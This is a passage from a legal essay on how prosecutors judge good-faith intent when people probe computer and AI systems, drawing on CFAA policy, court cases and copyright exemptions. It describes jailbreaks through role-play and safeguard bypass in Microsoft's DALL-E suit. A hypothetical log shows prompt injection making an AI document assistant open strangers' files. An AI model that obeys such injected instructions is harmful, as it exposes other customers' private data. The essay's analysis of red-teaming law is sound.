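HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, asked the Department to remove this doubt. In its letter of April 16, 2024, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA*, HackerOne pointed out that the 2022 policy was about research done for security purposes, so it might not protect people who test AI for bias, discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. HackerOne wanted the charging policy to clearly include good-faith red teaming for these harms, while still excluding extortion and the removal of large volumes of data. It also asked the government to help develop shared expectations for independent red teaming, including how to disclose flaws, and to adapt cybersecurity information-sharing arrangements to AI.

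The Department responded favorably but did not announce a new charging policy. Nicole Argentieri, who led its Criminal Division, gave a speech on October 2, 2024, published as *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. She said that red teaming could protect against discrimination and bias as well as security problems, and that the government should support good-faith research in the public interest. She also said the Department had asked the Copyright Office to consider clarifying that the security exemption applied to AI, including research into bias and other harmful outputs.

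Joan's lawyer would certainly quote that speech. If the Department thought the exemption needed only a clarification to cover bias research, a prosecutor would have a harder time insisting that nearly identical words in the manual exclude it. But Argentieri said only that much of this research "can be lawful", and she invited researchers to share concerns about how criminal statutes might apply to red teaming. Her invitation suggests that the charging policy had not already settled the question.

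She promised a revised version of the Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), which advises organizations on how to invite and handle reports of security flaws. Radical Compliance's *Justice Dept. Talks AI Concerns* (2024) accordingly treated the speech as a list of things companies should do. A company that follows such advice can give testers permission, which helps them a great deal, but the advice does not help testers whom no company has invited.

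HackerOne (2024) praised the speech a few days later. The Copyright Office refused the AI exemption that same month. By January 2026, HackerOne still had no further guidance from the Department, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The article quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The company launched a voluntary scheme for businesses instead.

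### Rewards and extortion

The manual's one example of bad faith is looking for security holes in order to extort the owners, even if the person doing it calls it research. The law firm Foley wrote in *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* that a traditional bug bounty should carry no risk under the policy, because a company that offers a reward in advance isn't being extorted.

The chatbot company has no bounty, so Joan would have to be more careful. She could reasonably report the jailbreaks and ask whether the company pays for such reports. If she wrote that she would publish the prompts unless it paid her $20,000, her demand would match the manual's example. An email that gives a publication date and mentions that she is available for consulting would be harder to judge. She may only be looking for work, but the company could easily read it as a threat.

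The example also doesn't cover someone whose purpose changes, such as a person who tests honestly, finds something valuable and only then thinks of demanding money. That person didn't search in order to extort, but they would have trouble meeting the requirement about how they used the findings, and a threat could be a separate crime under (a)(7).

### Who decides

A local federal prosecutor must consult the computer crime section in Washington before charging a tester under the CFAA. If the section formally objects to the charge in writing, the prosecutor's office must inform the Office of the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead. To bring a charge of exceeding authorized access over such an objection, the prosecutor's office needs the Deputy Attorney General's office to approve it.

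This favours people like Joan, since a customer with an account would normally face that charge. A tester who had no account and broke into a server would instead be accused of access without authorization, and in that case the local office could overrule the specialists after giving notice. Cases that affect national security have additional consultation and approval rules, which could matter if a tester targeted a model the government uses.

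The consultation rules are weaker during an investigation. As a best practice, prosecutors should talk to a local computer crime specialist before they demand electronic records, but they can act first if the evidence might disappear. Joan could therefore have lost months of work to an investigation before anyone in Washington considered whether she was a good-faith researcher.

If the Department charged her, she could not ask the judge to enforce the policy, which is only guidance for the Department's lawyers. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) argued that the policy was just the Department's agreement to exercise restraint and that researchers still needed legislation. The Department can also rewrite the policy, as it did with the 2014 version.

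The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that the policy also has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA or on state laws against unauthorized access. The company could still sue Joan if its losses met the threshold, and a state prosecutor could apply a state statute without considering the federal definition. One of the eight factors is whether another jurisdiction is likely to prosecute effectively if the federal government declines, so a federal refusal might even mean that a state has taken the case.

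These limits were clear from the start. In June 2022, *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (Dissent, 2022) carried a report by the journalist Brian Krebs that legal experts were still advising researchers to be cautious. SC Media's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and 'good faith' security research* reported that the government had more work to do on defining good faith, while a Justice official encouraged researchers to "take the W" (accept the win).

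### The 2026 order on AI-enabled hacking

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In Section 4, he directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcement of the CFAA, the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes, and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The section specifically includes people who use AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that someone then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The order doesn't mention good-faith research.

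Section 4 applies only to access that is already illegal, so it doesn't create a crime. It also concerns people who use AI to break into computers, whereas Joan is testing an AI system through her own account. It comes closer to covering testers who use prompt injection to make an AI assistant fetch a stranger's files, or who direct an AI agent to look for security holes in a company's servers. Many testers now use such agents, so the order could cover a lot of ordinary security research if the access is unauthorized.

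A prosecutor can follow both the order and the charging policy by giving priority to AI-enabled hacking while declining cases that turn out to be good-faith research. In doubtful cases, though, the order probably makes charges more likely. The manual already lists new areas of crime and novel techniques as reasons deterrence may matter more, and prosecutors now also have an instruction from the president. This affects Joan's bias study more than a conventional security test, because she can't be sure the good-faith clause covers her study.

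The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the enforcement priority as an ongoing task with no due date. In *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, Ilona Cohen wrote that it would matter whether the enforcement guidance included clear safe harbors for legitimate research.

The charging policy does not appear to have changed since 2022. The manual section is dated May 2022, and four months after the order, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) still quoted the policy's requirement about the defendant's knowledge as the current rule.

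## What do past prosecutions show?

The charging policy leaves prosecutors to judge good faith, so their past cases are the best guide to how they judge it. The Justice Department counted only 138 CFAA cases filed in 2011, 169 in 2012, 146 in 2013 and 194 in 2014. It filed 56,218 cases of all kinds in 2014, according to SC Magazine (2015), so about one in 290 was a CFAA case.

The department has called the prosecution of security researchers "extraordinarily rare", but SC Magazine also reported that it could not say how many it had prosecuted. Its impression may well be right, since even researchers who wanted Congress to narrow the CFAA described such prosecutions as "quite rare" in a signed statement published by the EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group).

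The figures are old, and the department does not appear to have published a comparable series since. The department's Bureau of Justice Statistics released a report on 2023 that covers the cases federal prosecutors declined as well as those they brought (BJS, 2025). But national totals can't show which defendants were testers. Counts by statute also leave out hacking that prosecutors charge as something else, such as wire fraud.

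### Security work as an excuse for theft

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes wireless networking equipment. In December 2020, while interviewing for another job, he used his administrator access to download gigabytes of the company's confidential data. He shortened how long the company kept the logs that would have exposed him, and he renamed his sessions to make colleagues look responsible. Ubiquiti then put him on the team that was repairing the damage from the breach.

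In January 2021 Sharp wrote to the company as an anonymous hacker and asked for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, in return for the data and the location of a "backdoor" into its systems. When Ubiquiti refused, he published some of the files. He lied to the FBI agents who searched his home in March, then posed as a whistleblower and gave journalists a false account of the breach. Ubiquiti's share price fell about 20%, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023).

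Sharp asked for no prison time. He said the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill" that made the network safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023). TechSpot reported that Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this, telling him it was not for him to "play God". She sentenced him to six years.

A company might hire a red team to stage a theft and even a ransom demand, but nobody at Ubiquiti had agreed to this one. A person running a drill also has no reason to publish the files or to keep lying once the FBI arrives. The judge's decision was easy, but she made it only at sentencing. *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal* (Lee, 2023) reports that Sharp had already pleaded guilty to intentional damage, wire fraud and false statements, while prosecutors dropped the extortion count. The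 damage charge suited an insider who opened the servers with his own credentials, because (a)(5)(A) doesn't require unauthorized access.

The case of Shakeeb Ahmed, a senior security engineer at a technology company, was closer to a typical bug report. In July 2022 he attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out trades automatically. He fed it fake prices so that it credited him with about $9 million in fees, which he withdrew. During negotiations, the exchange said he could keep $800,000, and Ahmed at one point said he would keep $1.8 million, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). He eventually returned all but about $1.5 million, on condition that the exchange did not go to the police.

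A few weeks later he took $3.6 million from a second exchange, Nirvana Finance. Nirvana offered him a "bug bounty" of up to $600,000 to return the money. He demanded $1.4 million, they failed to agree, and he kept it all. The $3.6 million was nearly everything Nirvana had, and the exchange soon shut down, according to the IRS's *Former security engineer sentenced to three years in prison* (2024).

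Ahmed told the judge at his plea hearing that he had informed the first exchange of its weaknesses (Lee, 2023). This was probably true, but he had taken the money first and then laundered it through several cryptocurrencies. Prosecutors also had his web searches, which included "wire fraud" and "how to prove malicious intent" in the month after he returned most of the first exchange's money (Fortune, 2023). An honest tester afraid of prosecution might search for the same things, so the laundering and the second theft are much stronger evidence.

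Prosecutors first charged Ahmed with wire fraud and money laundering, so a count of CFAA indictments would have missed him. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud. Prosecutors asked for four years in prison, while his lawyers asked for no prison time, partly because he had told the government about the Nirvana theft himself, according to CoinDesk's *Hacker Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison for Stealing Over $12M* (2024). The judge sentenced him to three years and ordered him to forfeit about $12.3 million.

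### The Uber intruders and permission after the fact

In both of Ahmed's thefts, the victim was willing to let him keep part of the money. Uber went further and wrote the excuse for the hackers who broke into its systems. In October 2016, Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre used stolen credentials to get into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. They found keys there to Uber's data on Amazon's servers. With another hacker's help, they downloaded files containing 57 million user records, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

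In November they wrote to Uber under an alias, claimed to have found a major vulnerability, enclosed a sample of the data and asked for money to delete the rest. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. In exchange they signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as research and omitted that they had downloaded data.

While Uber was still paying in instalments, the two men tried the same thing on LinkedIn with data from more than 90,000 accounts at its subsidiary Lynda.com. They told LinkedIn that a big corporation had already paid them and added, "we expect a big payment as this was hard work for us". LinkedIn tried to identify them and paid nothing. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit extortion, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (2019).

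Prosecutors also charged Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, who had helped draft the agreement. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier, very similar breach at Uber, and Sullivan hid the new breach from the agency. A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. He received three years of probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*.

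Sullivan's appeal against his misprision conviction raised the question of whether a break-in is still a felony if the company later agrees to treat it as authorized research, which matters to every uninvited tester. His lawyer, Christopher Cariello, said a company could change the terms of its own bounty programme whenever it wished, and that people did not get into trouble once they had a bounty agreement. One of the judges, M. Margaret McKeown, called this "retroactive pasting over", Courthouse News reported.

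McKeown (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Sullivan*, rejected the argument. The statute uses the present tense to forbid accessing a computer "without authorization", so a person must have permission at the moment of access. Glover and Mereacre had none, and no later contract could supply it. The court also refused to believe that Sullivan had thought otherwise. He had prosecuted computer crime himself, and a year after the break-in he still called the intruders "unauthorized" in an email to Uber's new chief executive.

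In a footnote, McKeown gave two practical reasons for not letting permission change after the event. A company could withdraw permission retroactively and make a lawful test a crime, and thieves could take data, demand a ransom and insist on a backdated bounty. The second reason is stronger because it roughly describes what happened at Uber. The first is weaker because a court could let owners forgive a break-in, which takes away nothing a tester relied on, without letting them criminalize an authorized test.

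*A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, complained that the decision took away companies' power to manage their own systems and exposed researchers who report flaws in good faith. The decision does expose them. If a tester breaks into an AI company's server uninvited, reports the hole within the hour, and gets a reward and a letter of thanks, the tester has still committed an offence under *Sullivan*, and the letter is only a reason for prosecutors not to bring a case. But if companies could erase the offence afterwards, Uber could have disposed of a crime whose main victims were its customers and drivers, who had no say in the agreement.

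The court did not decide whether a bounty programme can give researchers permission in advance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026), so the ruling still binds federal courts in the western states, including California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

### Two men who said they were exposing flaws

In 2010 Daniel Spitler noticed that AT&T's website would display an iPad owner's email address to anyone who requested a web address containing the serial number of that owner's SIM card. He wrote a script that tried likely serial numbers and collected about 114,000 email addresses. His associate Andrew Auernheimer, known online as Weev, helped improve the script and gave the list to the news site Gawker, which published some of it with the addresses obscured. Auernheimer did not ask AT&T for money. AT&T fixed the fault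 after journalists got in touch.

Auernheimer said he had exposed a careless company. Prosecutors used chat logs in which members of his circle discussed tricking the iPad owners into giving up passwords and betting against AT&T's shares. There is no sign that they did either. He had also gone to the press rather than to AT&T, which fits wanting attention at least as well as wanting to protect customers. A jury convicted him in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison and ordered him to pay $73,000 in restitution.

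To get the longer sentence under (a)(2), prosecutors said that the access had furthered another crime, a violation of New Jersey's computer crime law that consisted of the same conduct. NACDL's *CFAA Cases*, a page by an association of criminal defence lawyers that supported the defendant's appeal, calls this "stacking". Prosecutors got a felony conviction without proving any further aim.

In April 2014, after Auernheimer had spent about a year in prison, the Third Circuit threw out his conviction because the government had tried him in the wrong state. Neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been in New Jersey. The judges added in a footnote that they saw no evidence that the script had got past a password or any other barrier in the code. A court applying *Van Buren* today would have to start with whether the script had passed such a barrier, and if the page was open to everyone, the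 court would not get as far as considering the chat logs.

Nicholas Kloster's case at first looks like a clumsy attempt to win clients. In April 2024 he went into a Kansas City gym shortly before midnight. The next day he emailed one of the owners from his work address and attached his résumé. He explained how he had got past the login for the security cameras and into the router settings, and claimed to have helped more than 30 local businesses. Nobody had asked him to test the gym's security, but the email contained much of what a tester would put in an honest report.

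The indictment, *United States of America v. Nicholas Michael Kloster (2024)*, adds details less favorable to him. His monthly gym fee had dropped to $1, his photograph was gone from the gym's network, and staff concluded that he had stolen a nametag. A few weeks later he posted a picture that appeared to show him controlling the cameras, with the message "how to get a company to use your security service". In May he entered a closed area at a nonprofit, used a boot disk to get around the passwords on a computer, changed at least one of them and installed a private network connection. The nonprofit spent more than $5,000 on repairs.

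For the gym, prosecutors charged (a)(2) as a five-year felony, alleging that he acted for commercial advantage and private financial gain. They didn't explain in the indictment whether the gain was the cheap membership or the business he hoped to win. If it was the business, any uninvited tester who ends a report with an offer of paid help has some reason to worry.

No court had to decide this, because Kloster pleaded guilty in June 2025. According to the Justice Department's *KC Man Pleads Guilty for Computer Hacking* (2025), his plea was to reckless damage at the nonprofit, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. The announcement does not mention the gym. SecurityWeek's *Man Who Hacked Organizations to Advertise Security Services Pleads Guilty* describes advertising as his motive. That motive, if correct, would not necessarily make him an attacker in the sense that Sharp was,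 but what he did to the nonprofit's computer makes it hard to call him a careful tester.

### Arrests and threats without a conviction

Good evidence of an honest purpose does not always prevent an arrest. Iowa's state court administration had hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. In September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse at night, set off the alarm, waited for the deputies and showed them a letter of authorization. The sheriff still had them arrested because he believed that the courthouse belonged to the county and that the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

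Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglar's tools, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in January 2020. Six years later the county agreed to pay them $600,000 to settle their lawsuit. The dispute was about who could give permission, and the testers' good intentions did not resolve it. The case involved a physical break-in and state law rather than the CFAA, but the same thing could happen to someone testing an AI product that one company sells and another hosts.

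In October 2021, Josh Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri state website for looking up teachers' qualifications was sending their Social Security numbers to every visitor's browser, in the page's source code. He checked the numbers with three teachers and asked a cybersecurity professor to confirm the flaw. The newspaper told the state and held the story until officials had taken the page down.

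Governor Mike Parson called Renaud a hacker and referred the matter to the county prosecutor and the state police. The prosecutor, Locke Thompson, declined to bring charges in February 2022, though he said there was an argument that someone had broken the law. Renaud spent four months under investigation for reading what the state had sent him, even though he had done almost everything a cautious tester would do.

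Another journalist's case is still undecided. Federal prosecutors in Florida charged Timothy Burke over material he allegedly downloaded from the internet and disclosed, and the government is appealing to the Eleventh Circuit. It has called the issues "novel and complex", according to *USA v Burke Consolidated Motions (2026)*, a defence filing that opposes giving the government more time. Burke's stated purpose was journalism rather than testing, so the appeal is more likely to affect what counts as open material than what counts as good faith.

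### No criminal case about testing a model

No one appears to have both faced criminal charges for probing an AI model and claimed to be testing it. The nearest case is a civil suit Microsoft filed in federal court in Virginia in December 2024, at first against ten unnamed people. According to Microsoft, they took keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI service and wrote a program called de3u. The program let other people use the keys to make images with OpenAI's DALL-E model and helped them get past its content safeguards.

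Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. It also said it was preparing to refer members to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

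The suit makes claims under the CFAA, section 1201 of the copyright law, trademark law and the racketeering statute. The hacking claim rests mainly on the stolen keys, so Microsoft would have a good case even if the images had been harmless. A judgment in its favour would therefore not establish that a customer who gets past the same safeguards through their own account has broken into a computer system.

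The copyright claim could have been more informative, because it might have tested the Copyright Office's view that stolen logins and jailbreaks are unlikely to count as circumvention. But the suit doesn't appear to have produced a contested ruling on that point. Because the named defendants are abroad, it is more likely to end in a default judgment, which the plaintiff wins because no one shows up to argue the other side.

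The lack of criminal cases has several possible explanations. Prosecutors may be leaving honest testers alone, as the 2022 policy directs. A jailbreak through an ordinary account may not be an offence. Companies may also find it easier to close an account, as Midjourney did with Reid Southen, than to call the FBI, and a closed account leaves no court record. All of these explanations are probably true to some degree, but the absence of cases doesn't show how much each one matters.

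### What the court records leave out

The prosecutions of Sharp, Ahmed and the Uber intruders make the test of intent look accurate, but they show little about how well it works in harder cases, because prosecutors find cases like these the easiest to bring. The defendants took data or money, hid who they were and bargained over payment, and hardly anyone would mistake them for testers.

Suppose federal prosecutors review 100 intrusions, of which 60 are clearly thefts, 25 are clearly honest tests and 15 could be either. They charge all 60 thieves and one person from the unclear group. The court files would then cover only one of the 15 unclear cases, so readers couldn't tell how prosecutors sorted the other 14 or whether they got them right. But because nearly all 61 defendants were obvious criminals, readers might conclude, without enough evidence, that prosecutors can reliably recognize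 bad intent.

Measuring how well the intent test works would require the share of investigated testers whom prosecutors charged and the share of investigated attackers whom they let go. Court records can supply only part of the first figure, the number of testers charged, and only when those defendants can be recognized as testers. They contain nothing about the second, because an attacker who persuaded a prosecutor that the work was research would never appear in them.

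Guilty pleas reduce the evidence further. Sharp, Ahmed, Glover, Mereacre and Kloster all pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed what they said about security. Auernheimer went to trial, but the appeals court decided his case on whether he had been tried in the right place. As a result, very few of these cases required anyone to decide, on disputed evidence, whether the defendant was a tester or an attacker.

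Prosecution counts miss some of the harm to testers. The researchers who signed the EFF statement said that prosecutions were rare because the risk of one was often enough to make researchers or their universities drop or change projects. Some had abandoned work themselves. If they are right, a low number of prosecutions could reflect government restraint, fear among testers, or both.

The Justice Department could fill part of this gap by publishing short, anonymized accounts of the cases it declines to prosecute as good-faith research, including the facts that persuaded it. It does not appear to have published any since the policy took effect in 2022.

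## Which facts are used to prove intent?

Past cases show little about how prosecutors classify unclear ones, but the kinds of evidence they can use are well known. The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, the manual section that contains the charging policy, ends with a comment on how to prove that a person knew their access was unauthorized. Prosecutors can point to technology intended to limit access, a message that clearly told the person to keep out, or the person's own words and behavior. The Department says that in the large majority of its cases about exceeding authorized access, the system's operator had made some technical effort to protect the information.

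This is all evidence of knowledge, and testers usually leave as much of it as attackers do. Anyone who writes a jailbreak knows there is a safeguard to get past. A tester who writes "try to get round the file filter" in a test plan is following good practice, but a prosecutor could read the same line to a jury as an admission. Only evidence of purpose can separate testers from attackers. Purpose matters when prosecutors apply the good-faith policy, when they allege fraud or extortion, and when they seek the longer sentence for financial gain.

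Jurors also have to infer intent from outward facts. The Third Circuit's *Mental States*, a chapter of model instructions for federal juries, lets them consider what a person said, did and failed to do. They may infer that someone intended the natural and probable results of an act, though they don't have to. A juror could conclude that a person who sent a chatbot a million requests in an hour meant to slow it down. Jurors can also treat motive as a clue to intent.

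Silence is harder to use as evidence of intent. In *United States v. Waller* (2011), the Third Circuit reversed because the trial judge had invited jurors to infer intent from statements the defendant "omitted", a word that covered his silence after arrest. Jurors can probably still consider a tester's failure to tell the company about a flaw, because that is a failure to act.

### The factors in copyright law

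Section 1201 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, the copyright law, contains the nearest thing to an official list of evidence about good faith. Besides the temporary exemptions, it has permanent ones for encryption research, in subsection (g), and for security testing, in subsection (j).

For encryption research, a court must consider whether the person shared the findings in a way likely to advance knowledge or in a way that helps people infringe copyright, invade privacy or breach security. It must also consider whether the person is studying, working, trained or experienced in the field, and whether and when they told the copyright owner what they found. For security testing, it must consider whether the person used the findings solely to improve the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, and whether they used or kept them in a way that doesn't help anyone break the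 law.

Neither exemption applies to an act that violates the CFAA, so a tester can't use these factors as a defence to a hacking charge. The factors still help show which observable facts Congress considered signs of good faith. The U.S. Copyright Office describes the factors in (g) as nonexclusive, so other evidence may also count.

Blake Reid, of a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, said in *Library of Congress DMCA exemption hearings* (2015) that the test in (j) gave researchers too little certainty up front because it depended on how they later used the information. The Copyright Office has since recommended that Congress consider clarifying or abandoning the factors in (j), according to Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research*.

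Reid's criticism applies to much of the evidence about intent. The law concerns the person's state of mind at the time of access, but some of the most telling facts arise only afterward. The person can also arrange later facts more easily, because by then they may know whether anyone has noticed the access.

### Facts fixed before the test

Prior permission is the strongest evidence a tester can have, since it usually means there was no offence. It protects only work within the agreed scope, so a contract to test a chatbot's answers wouldn't cover the customer database behind it. An honest tester can stray outside that scope if a prompt leads an AI assistant into a system nobody thought to list. They can also get permission from the wrong party, as the sheriff believed had happened at the Iowa courthouse. An attacker could forge a permission letter, or get hired for a small test and use it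 as cover for a large theft.

Most uninvited testers have no permission to show, and asking for it can leave them worse off. In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. They counted 30 as responsive. Some gave consent, but most companies either wouldn't discuss permission or attached significant restrictions.

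A refusal is also clear written notice that access is unauthorized, which is one way the Department proves knowledge. A tester who goes ahead after a refusal therefore looks guiltier on the evidence than one who never asked. This gives testers a reason not to ask, even though asking first is considerate and subsection (g) requires a good-faith effort to get permission.

Affiliation suggests good faith because a university or security company gives a person an ordinary reason to run tests and a job to lose. But many honest testers have no affiliation because they are hobbyists or work alone. Attackers can also invent a company with a website in an afternoon, and some have real affiliations. Sharp and Ahmed both had senior jobs in technology.

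A test plan is better evidence of intent if the tester wrote it before sending the first prompt and can prove the date, for example by emailing it to a colleague. The tester can use it to set out what they want to learn, when they will stop and what they will do with any private data. Someone who finds a flaw by chance won't have a plan, and their notes may be messy. An attacker can easily fake a plan, but it is weak evidence unless they also follow it. If the plan was to stop after two files and the logs show 4,000, it counts against the person who wrote it.

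### What the person did during the test

How much data a person took is evidence of intent, but what they took and whether they stopped when they saw it are often more informative. Taking only enough to prove the flaw suggests a test, while copying everything suggests that the person wanted the data. The amount can mislead, though. An honest tester may ask an AI assistant for one record and get a thousand in a single reply. An attacker may need only one file, such as a list of passwords or a model's weights, and can look restrained by taking nothing else.

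Concealment mostly shows fear of being caught, though it usually looks like a guilty conscience, and testers have reasons to be afraid. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also surveyed more than 100 people who look for security flaws, and almost a quarter reported legal threats or legal action over their work, so a false name is a fairly natural precaution. A tester may also need a disguise to find out whether the company would detect an intruder. Altering the company's logs or making a colleague look responsible, as Sharp did, is much harder to explain innocently. An attacker who expects to be identified anyway can work openly under their own name to try to look honest.

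### Facts that arise afterward

A quick report to the company suggests that the person wanted the flaw fixed. But honest testers can be slow because they are checking the result, looking for someone to tell or waiting for a lawyer's advice. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes researchers who report through intermediaries or withhold public disclosure, partly to reduce their legal risk. An attacker can fake promptness by using the flaw for weeks and then reporting it as if it were new. The delay should therefore be measured from the first successful access in the logs, with some allowance for checking, rather than from the date the person claims to have found the flaw.

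A demand for money backed by a threat is much stronger evidence of bad faith than a request for a reward. The Third Circuit instructions state more generally that financial gain can lead one person to do something acceptable and another to commit a crime. An honest tester's badly worded email can be mistaken for a threat, especially if it is written in a second language. A careful attacker can avoid making a threat and wait for the company to offer a "bounty".

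Publication can also be evidence of either good or bad intent. In her 2024 recommendation, the Register of Copyrights noted that researchers who published jailbreak studies had tried to reduce the risk of harm by adding disclaimers, withholding the models' outputs, printing only a few examples, or shortening and redacting harmful text. One study opened with a disclaimer and abbreviated the outputs, and another contained seven examples. A third shortened the examples in its main text but included four complete outputs in an appendix, after a warning.

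Those complete outputs show why redaction is an imperfect test of good faith. Researchers may publish working details so others can check their results, or because a company has ignored their report. An attacker can redact a public paper and still sell the full version privately.

What someone does afterward is more useful for showing bad faith than good faith. Selling customer files is fairly clear evidence of a bad purpose, though the seller could have formed that purpose after a test that began honestly. A polite report could come from a tester or from an attacker who has noticed that the company is investigating.

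### What AI logs add

Someone who attacks a chatbot may leave hundreds of conversations in plain English. These seem to show more about what the person was thinking than the short list of commands and connections that an attack on an ordinary server may leave.

A prompt's words can't be taken at face value, however. The Copyright Office describes a jailbreak in which a chatbot refused a question about malware but answered when the question was hidden in a fictional role-play. A tester may type "I want to poison my husband" to see whether the safeguard reacts, and a poisoner may claim to be a safety researcher because that sometimes works. A defendant's own statements, one of the Department's categories, are therefore much less reliable in prompts than in emails to friends.

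The range of requests may be better evidence of intent. In one study that the Copyright Office discusses, researchers tried jailbreaks on 13 kinds of forbidden request, including malware, fraud, hate speech, political lobbying and health advice. Someone who wants to write malware has little reason to ask for lobbying material. But a tester who specializes in malware would make an equally narrow range of requests, and an attacker could easily add unrelated questions.

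The number of attempts is easy to misread because safeguards based on statistical models don't always give the same result. The Copyright Office cites tests in which Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests, but also 2% to 5% of helpful ones. A few blocked prompts in someone's history therefore prove very little about the person's intent.

Suppose a safeguard blocks 98% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average to succeed once, and could then stop. A tester who wants to measure the failure rate has to continue. In 200 attempts the tester would expect four successes, but could easily get one or seven by chance. In 2,000 attempts the number of successes would usually fall between 28 and 52, which gives a much better estimate of the rate. So a careful tester may send far more forbidden prompts than an attacker. The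 person's actions after the first success are probably better evidence of intent than the total number of attempts.

Testers who delete a model's outputs can look like they are destroying evidence, but if they keep them, they hold a collection of malware or strangers' data. It is usually best to keep harmful text encrypted for as long as the study needs it, delete personal data once the company has confirmed the flaw, and record both decisions. An attacker can follow the same routine while keeping another copy elsewhere.

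Companies can link accounts through payment cards, phone numbers and internet addresses. A second account opened after a ban suggests that the person knew they were unwelcome. A second account can also be a sign of care, if the tester is injecting from one of their own accounts into another. The link may also be wrong, because people in the same laboratory often share an internet address. In a California state court, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) would require prosecutors to prove beyond a reasonable doubt each fact essential to an inference about intent. They would have to prove that both accounts belonged to one person if the inference depended on it.

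The company holds most of these records, and it may also be the tester's accuser. The Department of Justice notes that electronic evidence often disappears after very short retention periods. Testers should therefore keep their own copies of their prompts, including the ones that failed.

### One set of logs, two readings

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that reads and summarizes customers' documents. After a complaint, it gives prosecutors these records:

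| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| March 3 | A customer using account A asks for other customers' files 40 times. The assistant refuses each time and replies that the files are private. |
| March 4 | The company suspends account A and emails the customer to say why. |
| March 5 | Someone opens account B from the same internet address, with a different card and phone number. |
| March 5 to 7 | The user of account B sends 600 versions of a hidden instruction, waiting longer after each rate-limit error. The 38th version opens a stranger's file, and 11 later versions also work. |
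| March 7 | The user downloads two of the 12 files, one of them a payroll list, and deletes the chat history. |
| March 29 | The company receives an unsigned email that describes the flaw and asks whether it pays for reports. |

The prosecutor first argues that the customer knew the files were off limits, because the assistant had refused 40 times and the company had sent a written explanation. The customer came back under new details to avoid the suspension, and used a script that slowed down to escape notice. After hundreds of attempts they took a payroll list, which an identity thief would want. They then deleted the evidence, waited 22 days and asked for money without giving a name. The prosecutor concludes that the report was an attempt to get paid for a break-in.

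The defence lawyer accepts that the customer opened both accounts but explains the purpose differently. The waiting times follow OpenAI's published advice on rate limits, which many programmers use. The customer sent another 562 versions after the first success to measure how often the safeguard failed, which was 2% of the time. They downloaded two of the 12 files as proof, and deleted the chat so that a stranger's payroll data wouldn't stay in their account. They spent the 22 days writing up the results and finding a lawyer, who advised them not to sign the email. They asked about a reward but made no threats.

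Both sides agree that the customer knew the files were closed, so the defence reading probably wouldn't defeat a basic (a)(2) charge. It mainly supports declining the case, or rejecting the claim of financial gain that would make the offence a felony. As in Joan's case, doubt about the purpose would weaken the customer's argument for declining the case but help them against the claim of financial gain.

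The 562 later attempts fit the defence's interpretation better, because a thief with a working instruction would be more likely to reuse it on one account after another than to keep testing new versions. The payroll list is the hardest fact for the defence to explain, since a screenshot with the names covered would have proved the flaw. The most useful evidence would come from outside the company's records, such as a dated plan for 600 trials, which would support the customer's story, or a message offering the payroll list to a buyer, which would refute it.

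### Do these facts favour institutions?

Testers who have an employer can more easily produce several of the facts that help their case. A university researcher may have a supervisor who approved the plan, secure storage and a lawyer to check the report. An independent tester may have done the same test just as carefully but have only a text file and some screenshots as evidence. If prosecutors give weight to affiliation and neat records, they may judge a person's resources more than their intent.

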